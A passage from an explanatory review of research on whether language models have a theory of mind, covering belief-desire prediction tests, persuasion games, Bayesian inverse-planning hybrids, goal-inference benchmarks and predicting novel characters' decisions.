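If John likes both fruits, he chooses the nearby box regardless of what he thinks the containers hold. If he likes only apples, he crosses the room to the basket only when he thinks the box has just oranges and the basket has apples, alone or mixed with oranges. That is 2 of the 9 pairs of beliefs. The count is the same if he likes only oranges, so the basket is the correct prediction for 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes. The box is correct for the other 23, including two in which he expects to find only fruit he dislikes in both containers and so has no reason to walk to the basket.

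A program that always answered "box" would therefore be right on 207 of the 243 prompts (23/27, or 85.2%), so an agreement score in the eighties is possible without using any information about John.

Muchovej and colleagues handle this by comparing GPT-4o's answers with several simple rules. The full rule, HumanToM, uses beliefs, desires and cost. The others are *ablated*, meaning they leave out at least one of these, and the cost-only rule always predicts the near option. If GPT-4o always answered "box", it would match the cost-only rule perfectly. An earlier version of the paper (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) gives the percentages.

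| Rule uses | GPT-4o's agreement, ContainerWorld | GPT-4o's agreement, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Cost only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Beliefs only, or desires only | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o agrees best with the full rule in both worlds, which is the evidence for coherence. The low figures at the bottom may partly reflect the scoring. A rule without cost often has no preference between the containers, and the zeros suggest that the scoring counts "no preference" as disagreement. If so, the rule with beliefs and desires has a definite answer in only 72 prompts, those where exactly one container seems to hold something John likes, so no model could agree with it more than 29.6% of the time. GPT-4o's 28.0% would then mean that it agreed with the rule in 68 of those 72 prompts.

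### What didn't carry over to the film festival

In MovieWorld, GPT-4o agreed with the full rule 25 percentage points less often than if it had always answered "5 minutes". It seems to have lost track of what Alex believes and wants, but the percentages allow a more precise diagnosis if every answer was one of the two options.

The cost-only rule always predicts "box", so GPT-4o's 74.1% agreement with it means GPT-4o answered "box" 180 times and "basket" 63 times. GPT-4o agreed with the full rule in 212 prompts, so 34 of its 63 "basket" answers must have been correct. The same arithmetic for MovieWorld gives 110 answers of "5 minutes" and 133 of "90 minutes". Combining these counts with the scores for the rule that ignores cost shows how many of GPT-4o's correct answers came from each type of prompt.

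| What the character believes | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Only the far or late option has something he likes | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Only the near or early option does | 34 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| Both do, or neither does | 144 of 171 | 85 of 171 |

When beliefs and likes settled the choice, GPT-4o was right in 68 of 72 prompts about fruit and 61 of 72 about films. It did much worse on film prompts where only the waiting time could decide, sending Alex to the late film about half the time despite a 90-minute wait. Muchovej and colleagues think the change from effort to time probably explains the drop. GPT-4o carried over the use of beliefs and desires to the new setting with some loss, but mostly failed to carry over the idea that people avoid unnecessary effort or waiting.

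Some of that failure may come from the test, because the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. John can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but Alex can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. If he dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film, and if he likes both genres, an action-romance might be worth waiting for. These two cases cover 36 of the 171 prompts in the bottom row, so they can't explain all 86 mismatches.

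The questions may also differ. In the prompts printed with *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short paper on the same experiment, the ContainerWorld question is which container John *would* take fruit from, while the MovieWorld question is which screening Alex *should* go to. "Should" sounds like a request for advice, and a good adviser would go by the real genres. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have done that, since it chose the late film in all 28 of the 36 top-row prompts where the real genres favour the early one.

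The main test of abstractness is the correlation between GPT-4o's probabilities in the two worlds, which would be 1 if they rose and fell in step and 0 if they were unrelated. For action predictions it was 0.48. The same problem with cost could explain much of the shortfall. Two sets of plain choices, with the far option chosen 63 times in one and 133 times in the other, can't correlate above 0.54, even if every "basket" is paired with a "90 minutes". That limit is only a rough guide, because the published figure uses probabilities.

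Muchovej and colleagues also tested the reverse inference. They told GPT-4o what the character did and some of what he believed or liked, and asked it to infer his other beliefs and preferences.

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Prompts per world | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
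| Desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The figure for desires is the most worrying for goal inference, but the actions often give little evidence of what the character likes. If John takes fruit from a box that he believes holds apples, we learn nothing about whether he likes oranges, yet the model must still answer that question. Sensible guesses about oranges and romance films could reasonably differ, since more people may dislike romance films. A fairer comparison would count only the prompts where the action determines the answer.

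### Checking inferences against predictions

The consistency test stays within one world. Suppose John believes that the box has oranges and the basket has apples, and he walks to the basket. To use invented numbers, suppose that GPT-4o, when asked to predict his action under each of three possible preferences, gives the basket a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.1 if he likes only oranges and 0.2 if he likes both.

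The strict check applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that John likes only apples is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the other two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.17. Muchovej and colleagues then ask GPT-4o directly what John likes. If it answers 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, its inference doesn't follow from its own predictions. They correlate the two sets of numbers over all the prompts.

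The lenient check tests only whether the inferred mental state would produce the action. "Likes only apples" is still the top answer at 0.40, and GPT-4o predicts the basket when given that answer, so the inference passes. If the top answer had been "likes both", GPT-4o would have predicted the box, and the inference would have failed.

The strict check assumes that every set of likes is equally probable at the start, but most people like both apples and oranges. If we instead start with a probability of 0.6 for "likes both" and 0.2 for each of the others, the probability that John likes only apples falls from 0.75 to 0.56. GPT-4o could be reasoning this way and lose marks on the strict check, but it would not lose them on the lenient check.

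In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's inferences had no positive correlation with what its predictions implied. In MovieWorld, the short paper gives correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for the two together. The lenient check gave these pass rates:

| What GPT-4o had to infer | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

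A random answer about beliefs and desires would pass this check half the time, because GPT-4o predicts either the box or the basket for any combination of them, and the prompts present both actions equally often. GPT-4o passed on 10 of 18 prompts in ContainerWorld, about what guessing would give, but on 16 of 18 in MovieWorld, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. That seems right for ContainerWorld but too strong for MovieWorld, where GPT-4o usually gave an explanation that fitted its own predictions.

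### What a rerun would need to show

All of these results come from one model, which the team queried in November 2024. There seem to be no published results on these two worlds for any other model. The team expects other models to do similarly, citing earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on models that predict sequences well without recovering the rules behind them, but allows that larger models might develop a theory of mind.

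The team read GPT-4o's answers from its next-token probabilities. Some developers didn't provide these, including Anthropic for Claude 3.5, so the method can't be used on every model. The probabilities are also slightly off for words that the model splits into two tokens, such as "dislikes". GPT-4o had to answer immediately in a fixed format, without reasoning first.

The biggest gap is that nobody gave these prompts to people. The full rule is a formula for what a rational person would do. Muchovej and colleagues expect a real theory of mind to score at or near the maximum on every check, but people might not. If readers disagreed about whether Alex would wait for a pure action film, their correlation between worlds would also fall below 1, and GPT-4o's 0.48 would look less bad.

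Reasoning models would need a different procedure, because they write out their steps before answering and the probability of the final word mostly reflects those steps. Researchers would have to ask each question many times and count the answers. They should also report separately the 36 prompts where the far option is right, because a model that always answers "the box" would get all of them wrong.

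A high score on action predictions alone wouldn't be very informative, because the prompts state what John believes and likes, so a reasoning model can write out the rule and apply it 243 times. It would be more impressive if the model's inferences matched its predictions, provided that it made them in separate conversations. The tests should also vary how long Alex has to wait and how far John has to walk. As the wait grows from 10 minutes to 90 to a whole day, the model should become steadily less likely to predict that Alex waits, and the same should happen as John's walk gets longer. For goal inference, the best addition would be a prompt that leaves out John's likes and describes an earlier choice of his, so that the model has to work out what he likes from one scene and use it in the next.

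The results of such a rerun are hard to predict. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more robust to reworded stories. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, and that more reasoning effort lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

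### Choosing what to tell someone

Another way to test for a causal model is to have a language model change what somebody does. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game in which a persuader wants a listener to pick a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the listener lacks four of them. Learning two of the missing facts would make the listener pick the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would make it pick a different one. So the persuader has to work out which facts to mention.

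In the main experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions honestly but offered no other information. The persuader could see the listener's values and what it already knew in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition. Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who first played a role with assigned values and later used their own. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and human persuaders succeeded.

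| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Mentioning facts at random would persuade the program at most 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the program knew and wanted. It also asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations. They add that the same pattern could come from weak multi-step planning, or from o3 being used to more cooperative partners.

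The revealed condition is closest to forward prediction, because the persuader has to predict which proposal the listener will choose after hearing each possible set of facts. o3 did far better than people in this condition. It seems to be weaker at finding out someone's goal than at using a goal it already has. An earlier version of the game, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), also suggests this. When the format made OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) choose on every turn between asking a question and stating a fact, it won 80% of its hidden games, though it played only 20. Reminders had a similar effect on SimpleToM, where models had the relevant information but often didn't use it unprompted.

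o3's success with human listeners says much less about theory of mind. Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People volunteered information, and they would switch to the persuader's proposal when it was as good for them as their own.

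Newer models are better at acting on what others know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), 28 models played a game in which they could pay to tell a teammate what was in a container, and should do so only if the teammate's information was out of date. Without written reasoning, models released before GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance, while some more recent ones reached human level. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

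In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to move people and objects between rooms until certain characters held certain beliefs, some true and some false. Each of the 120 goals appeared in five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, but its success depended more on the setting than theirs did.

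## Inferring goals from described moves in small environments

The ContainerWorld prompts state which fruit John likes, and the false-belief stories state that he wants his cat. In ordinary life, people often have to infer what someone wants from where they go. To test whether language models can do this, researchers give them short descriptions of a person moving through a maze, past some restaurants or around a flat. These places are small enough for a program to calculate a reasonable answer to compare with the language model's.

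### Working backwards from a planner

Inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues set it out in 2009, starts with a planner, a program that finds good routes to a goal. For each goal the agent might have, the planner gives the probability of every move the agent made. Bayes' rule turns these into a probability for each goal:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(move 1 | goal) × P(move 2 | goal) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need dividing by their total. P(goal) is the goal's probability before the agent moves.

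People don't always take the best route, so the planner uses the exp(βQ) rule from Mara's story, known as *softmax*:

P(move | goal) = exp(β × Q(move)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available moves

Here Q(move) is minus the number of steps in the shortest route that begins with that move. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always takes a shortest route.

Suppose Alice is on an open grid and can step north, south, east or west. A gold trophy is three steps north of her, and a silver one is two steps north and two steps east. Both are equally likely to be her goal, and β is 1. If she wants gold, her route takes 3 steps if she starts north and 5 if she starts in any other direction, so the probability that she goes north is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.71. If she wants silver, north and east are equally good, and each has a probability of 0.44. She goes north,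 north again and then east.

| Alice's move | Probability if she wants gold | Probability if she wants silver | Probability that she wants gold, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| North | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| East | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The first two steps lead towards both trophies, but they make gold more likely because someone after silver could just as well have gone east. The third step takes her away from gold and makes silver the more likely goal. With β at 2, the final probability of silver would be 0.94 instead of 0.74, since a more careful walker would rarely step away from her goal.

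The result can then be used to predict Alice's moves in a new grid. If silver is directly to her west and gold directly to her east, the predicted probability is 0.55 that she goes west and 0.26 that she goes east.

A planner needs an exact map and exact rules, which psychologists used to write by hand for each experiment. A story in plain English has neither, so researchers have built hybrids in which a language model handles the text and a program does some or all of the inference. Comparing a hybrid with the same language model on its own helps to show which part of the inference the model does poorly.

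### Trophies, keys and doors

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used the language model for translation. They wrote 18 descriptions of a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In three of the four versions of the game, some trophies are behind locked doors and Alice picks up keys. Any key opens any door in the first version, a key opens only doors of its own colour in the second, and only doors of a *different* colour in the third. The fourth version has no doors, just distances and directions. Forty-six people rated how likely each trophy was to be Alice's goal.

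In the hybrid, GPT-3.5 turned each description into code for the layout, the rules and Alice's moves. A program then generated a map that fitted the code and applied inverse planning, starting with higher probabilities for nearer trophies. The hybrid's probabilities correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93. When Ying and colleagues asked language models for the ratings directly, the correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 (March 2023). GPT-3.5 encoded the stories well enough for a program to get humanlike answers from them, although its own answers barely correlated with people's.

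The unusual key rule caused some of the worst errors. In one story, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a red key. Under the rule, her key opens the green door, so she probably doesn't want the bronze trophy. GPT-3.5's ratings for this story correlated negatively with people's, as they would if it had assumed that red keys open red doors. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero.

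Both models also made mistakes when a story had no special rule to remember. In one such story, the silver trophy is 3 steps south of Alice, the bronze is 5 steps south, and she walks 4 steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, since she would have stopped a step earlier for the silver. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both favoured silver. The first three steps fit both trophies equally well, so ignoring the fourth step and favouring the nearer trophy would lead to the same answer.

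The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models used alone. GPT-3.5 received two or three worked examples for translation, but neither model received any for rating, and the rating prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also designed the map generator for this game, so the 0.93 partly reflects their understanding of the game.

### Twenty hypotheses about lunch

Gelpí and Xue's hybrid system, LAIP, uses a language model instead of a planner to estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis about what the person wants. A program then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule.

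In the main task used to test LAIP, someone walks between rooms to choose a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant, any of which may be closed. In one walk, he goes far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. This fits a person who likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o (2024) had included this ranking in its list of 20 hypotheses. When asked directly for the probabilities, it gave the right hypothesis 1.2%, compared with 48.4% using LAIP. When the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

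Gelpí and Xue then tested seven language models on ten walks, breaking the method into stages. The table shows how closely the probabilities from five of the models correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

| Model | Asked directly | Told to think step by step | LAIP's steps in one prompt | LAIP, but the model applies Bayes' rule | Full LAIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
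| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o did as well as the program once it had a table of probabilities for each move, so it could handle the arithmetic. It didn't produce such a table by itself, even when told to think step by step, but a prompt that spelled out the procedure recovered most of the lost performance. The smaller models also needed the program to do the arithmetic.

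These results suggest that the models of 2024 were better at predicting actions from goals than at inferring goals from actions. Their predictions of what someone who wants Japanese food would do were good enough to use in Bayes' rule, as in the formula for Mara. They were bad at inferring what someone wanted from what he did, unless something made them go through those predictions first. Similarly, models in SimpleToM could say what Mary was unaware of but didn't use it to predict her actions. The ideal observer is only a formula, and Gelpí and Xue had no human answers for these walks. But GPT-4o's direct answers were so far from the formula's that reasonable differences of opinion seem unlikely to explain the gap.

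In a less artificial story, Carol watches her colleague Alice choose four lunches so that she can book a restaurant for Alice's birthday. Alice picks Thai food when she is in a neighbourhood that has it. Another day they are in a small town with little except fast food, and on another she is ill and needs something plain. GPT-4o on its own put 62% of its probability on explanations such as a love of comfort food, a tight budget or a taste for simple home cooking. It gave less than 5% to a love of Thai or Indian food, which were two of her real preferences. LAIP gave these 37%. A meal that anyone would have eaten in her situation is weak evidence of Alice's tastes, just as walking past a closed café is no evidence of Mara's. GPT-4o seems to have counted every meal as evidence, though this is only one story.

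### Mazes, food trucks and an astronaut

NIPE's designers had to build its game in advance. In LIRAS, a later hybrid by several of the same researchers, a language model writes a new model of the world and the agent for each task (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*). Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, reads the instructions and pictures of the agent's moves, then writes code for the rules, the possible goals and what the agent can see. An inverse planning program then uses this code to infer the agent's goal from its moves.

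The tasks come from psychology experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and onlookers rate what he wants and what he believes about trucks he can't see. In another, an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain to collect packages, and onlookers rate how much he values each package and how hard each terrain is to cross. In the mazes, a player collects keys to reach one of four gems, under different rules about keys. The table shows correlations with people's ratings. In the second column of figures, Gemini wrote the code but then judged the answer itself, without the inverse planning program.

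| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini with its own code | OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | Full hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: difficulty of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Maze: one key for each door | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
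| Maze: two keys for each door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Maze: keys open other colours | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Maze: two players working together | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The second column is the clearest evidence in this line of work that a model can set up a problem correctly and still judge it badly. The program matched people using Gemini's code, but the code helped Gemini itself little outside the mazes, or in some of the mazes.

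o3, a reasoning model, had caught up with the hybrid in four of the five mazes. There wasn't much further to go, because the ratings of one half of the human participants correlated with those of the other half at only 0.73 to 0.80. The hybrid was still well ahead on the food trucks and on how much the astronaut valued the packages. Since o3 had to interpret the pictures itself, some of its errors could be failures to see the scene correctly.

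Making the keys reusable should change the inferred goal. In one maze, people judged the same moves under two rules. When each key worked only once, they thought the player was heading for gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have taken a closer key. When keys were reusable, the key the player was approaching could also open the way to A, and people rated the two gems about equally likely. o3 did the reverse, rating the gems similarly likely with single-use keys and favouring B with reusable ones. This is only one example, and across the 16 mazes with reusable keys, the margins of error for o3 and the hybrid overlap slightly.

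A related experiment was about beliefs instead of goals. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents LaBToM, a hybrid system that rates sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty" about a player searching boxes for keys. The player's goal and beliefs are not stated. A small Llama model translates the sentence into a formula, and a program infers the beliefs from the player's moves.

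LaBToM's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76. GPT-4o (May 2024) reached at most 0.52, when given pictures, a written account of the moves and examples of human ratings. A version of LaBToM that assumes the player simply moves closer to the gem, without planning to fetch a key first, reached 0.40. GPT-4o gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people thought unlikely, and Ying and colleagues conclude that it struggles to account for evidence against a claim. In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and goes back towards box 3. People were at first inclined to agree that the player believed box 3 was empty, but became less so once the player turned back.

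### The cabinet that Mary closes

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, tested evidence of this kind in simulated flats. Their benchmark has 300 questions about what a person searching for household objects wants, each with two possible answers. The full version includes videos, but a text-only version works with ordinary language models. There are four kinds of question:

- **True belief.** James has seen the apples and left them, and now he walks to a cabinet that contains wine. He probably wants wine.
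- **False belief.** Mark walks to a cabinet that contains a water glass, but the question says that he doesn't think there is one inside. He probably wants something else.
- **Updated belief.** Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it again. She probably doesn't want chips.
- **Future actions.** William is walking towards a part of the kitchen with several places to search. He probably wants something that he could find further along his path.

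The table gives the percentage of correct answers from text alone. The LAIP scores are from Gelpí and Xue.

| Question | People | GPT-4 | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 85.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| False belief | 76.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Updated belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 80.4 |
| Future actions | 68.3 | 42.7 | 64.3 |
| All | 74.0 | 34.0 | 67.5 |

GPT-4 answered 2 of the 75 updated-belief questions correctly, consistently choosing the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that it assumed the goal had to be something in the container the person had opened. If so, it failed to account for the most informative move in the story, closing the container, since someone who wanted chips and had just found them in a cabinet would be unlikely to close it. After seeing two worked examples, GPT-4 answered all the false-belief questions correctly but none of the updated-belief questions. LAIP,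 which scores each move under each possible goal, raised GPT-4's accuracy on updated-belief questions from 2.7% to 80.4%, above the human score, but barely helped with false-belief questions.

Jin and colleagues' hybrid shows that a Bayesian program can't make up for poor probability estimates. The program took its probabilities for each move from one of two small language models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2. With the models as released, the hybrid got 46% and 49% of the goal questions right from text, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the models on records of simulated people's behaviour raised these scores to 62% and 59%.

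### Models released since GPT-4o

The tests so far used models from 2025 or earlier. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested some newer models on four planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. The prompt gives the rules, the starting position, some of the agent's actions and a list of possible goals, and the model assigns each goal a probability. Because the prompt supplies the goals, this tests only how well a model weighs them.

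They compared the models with a program that uses *landmarks*, the actions an agent must take to reach a given goal by any route. The program gives the highest rating to the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the listed actions. The table shows how often each method's top-rated goals included the true one, depending on how much of the agent's plan the prompt listed.

| Method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
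|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4 improved with more evidence but still failed to identify the goal in more than a fifth of the complete plans, even though working out the final position should have been enough. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, nearly matched the program on complete plans. Its score with 10% of the plan overstates how well it identified the goal, because it named an average of 4.9 goals as tied for most likely.

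Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models can't integrate evidence as it accumulates, and that GPT-4o's explanations often mention facts that its probabilities don't reflect. But the amount of reasoning may matter more than the model. GPT-OSS wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote only about 1,200, not much more than GPT-4o. The required format also puts the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason first has to give them immediately. GPT-5.4 might do much better if it worked through the actions, as GPT-OSS apparently did. The prompt also doesn't say that actions may be missing, which led some models to treat a position halfway through the plan as its end.

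A model can also learn to do the weighing itself. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to watch somebody's moves and propose several goals with probabilities. They rewarded the models for proposing goals that made the moves likely, so the training never needed to state the true goal. In their view, by contrast, next-word prediction doesn't explicitly teach a model to infer the causes of behaviour. On two-choice questions about a grid, training more than doubled the accuracy of both models they tried, each of which had scored below 48% beforehand. On the household questions from MMToM-QA, their best model was competitive with the best commercial systems in a comparison that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

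Models also guessed what a person was trying to do so that a helper could assist. The helper had to keep up with the person, so the large models answered without reasoning. In the grid, where a simulated person was bringing two coloured blocks together, helpers that relied on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash saved no time. The models' guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction. Helpers that used the trained models made the person 23% to 25% faster. But only the trained models were told in their prompt that people fetch the nearer block first.

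The advantage was much smaller in the household version, where the best trained model gave a speed-up of 19.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 17.7% and GPT-5.2 9.4%. In tests with 12 real people, Gemini gave 23.4% and the trained model 19.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The weights on the goals mattered in the household tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to name only its best guess, the speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3%.

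The hybrids' lead over the best language models has therefore shrunk, most obviously when the language models can reason at length before answering. The strongest reasoning models of 2026 seem to have no published results on the food-truck, astronaut and reusable-key tasks, so how much of the lead remains there is unknown.

### Alice in a second maze

None of these experiments tests whether a model can use an inferred goal to predict actions in a new environment. The most direct test would describe Alice's moves in one maze, then put her in another with the trophies in different places and ask the model for her first move. No published study seems to have done this with a language model. Some of Zhang and colleagues' questions come close, since they ask which block a person will pick up next, but the layout stays the same and the prompt reveals half of the goal. Ying and colleagues changed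 the rules of their mazes, but asked about the player's goal, not what the player would do.

The test would be easy to build from the game-show stories, because a planner can supply the expected answers for any pair of maps. If Alice turns east towards silver in the first map and silver is to the west in the second, a model that had learned only her direction would wrongly predict that she goes east again. Asking the model in a separate conversation which trophy she wants would help to locate the error. A model that answers "silver" but still predicts east can infer the goal but fails to use it, whereas one that answers "gold" and predicts east has misread her first three steps.

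## Predicting the decisions of characters in novels

The hardest kind of new situation is one in which a familiar character makes a new decision. The short stories and mazes contain too little information about any agent to test this. A novel may include hundreds of pages about a character before a big decision, followed by the decision itself.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Character is Destiny*, built LifeChoice, a benchmark of 2,512 decisions that characters make in 470 novels. The model gets the story up to the decision, in full or condensed, and picks one of four options, so guessing would score 25%.

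### Valjean and the man in the dock

One item comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, a former convict, has become a respected mayor under a new identity. A court is about to convict an innocent man who looks like him. Valjean could keep silent, persuade the man to run away, tell the court the truth, or look for a legal loophole that would save them both. In the novel he goes to court and gives himself up.

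The three wrong options, or distractors, are also things somebody in his position might do. Xu and colleagues wanted them to be plausible for an arbitrary person, so that common sense about people in general would not be enough to pick the right answer. Their other example is Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, whose father has been badly hurt in an attack. Asking the government for help would be reasonable for a navy man who once trusted it. But Michael has since seen the police protecting his father's enemy, so he takes revenge himself.

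GPT-4 wrote the items using material from SuperSummary, a website where literary experts publish character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses. It chose each decision, stated the character's motive, and wrote the scenario and the options. Ten students then scored the items, and Xu and colleagues kept those that averaged more than 6 out of 8.

GPT-4 had a summary of the whole book when it wrote the scenarios, so they can include events from later in the story. For example, the Valjean scenario says he has already adopted the girl Cosette, but in the novel he fetches her only after the trial. This error doesn't reveal the answer, but others might.

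### Fitting a novel into a few pages

The text before a decision is often more than 100,000 tokens long, so Xu and colleagues condense it into a profile with two parts. The first is a description of the character's personality and history, up to 5,000 tokens long. GPT-3.5 writes it by summarising the book in chunks, or Xu and colleagues take it from the SuperSummary experts and cut it off at the decision. The second part is a few passages from the novel. A search program finds them by matching the text to the question, using either shared words or *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

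A search based on the question can easily miss passages that explain a decision. In one example, Jaime Lannister from *Game of Thrones* has to decide what to do about an invading army of the dead. His decision depends partly on his conversations with Brienne of Tarth, which have made him question his loyalties but have nothing to do with the army.

CharMap, the method Xu and colleagues propose, adds a step before the search. The model reads the description and the question and picks out episodes that might influence the choice, in this case the talks with Brienne and a deception by Jaime's sister Cersei. The program then searches the novel for passages about those episodes. One of the passages it finds ends with Jaime riding north, which nearly answers the question. Some of CharMap's advantage could therefore come from finding passages that reveal the decision.

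The table shows the percentage of decisions that two models predicted correctly.

| What the model got | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by shared words | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Passages found by embeddings | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Best automatic description | 48.2 | 48.9 |
| Expert description | 55.2 | 56.9 |
| Expert description and passages | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| CharMap | 64.2 | 64.9 |

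OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored highest, with 61.12% with the expert description and passages and 65.28% with CharMap. Models given the same full profile differed by less than four points, while changing the profile changed GPT-4o's score by more than 35 points.

The expert descriptions did seven or eight points better than the automatic ones. This may be only because GPT-3.5, which wrote the automatic ones, was a fairly weak summariser. But the experts had also read the endings, and someone who knows what Jaime will do is likely to dwell on his doubts, even in a description that stops before he acts.

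### Students with the same profiles

Three students read six novels they had never heard of and predicted 92.01% of the characters' decisions correctly, about 27 percentage points more than the best model. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the students had the full text up to each decision while the models had a profile. Xu and colleagues also gave students the profiles.

| What they got | Students | GPT-4o |
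|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.01 | not tested |
| Expert description and passages | 66.83 | 60.07 |
| CharMap | 72.17 | 64.22 |

Given the same profile, the students scored only seven or eight points higher than the models. They scored 20 to 25 points lower than they did with the novel itself, so much of the main reported gap may come from information the profiles leave out.

Models that read the whole text still did far worse than the students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored 59.75% this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.32%. Both did at least 11 points better than with the automatic descriptions, but no better than with an expert description and a few passages. The profiles lose information, and these models also got less out of a novel than a careful reader does.

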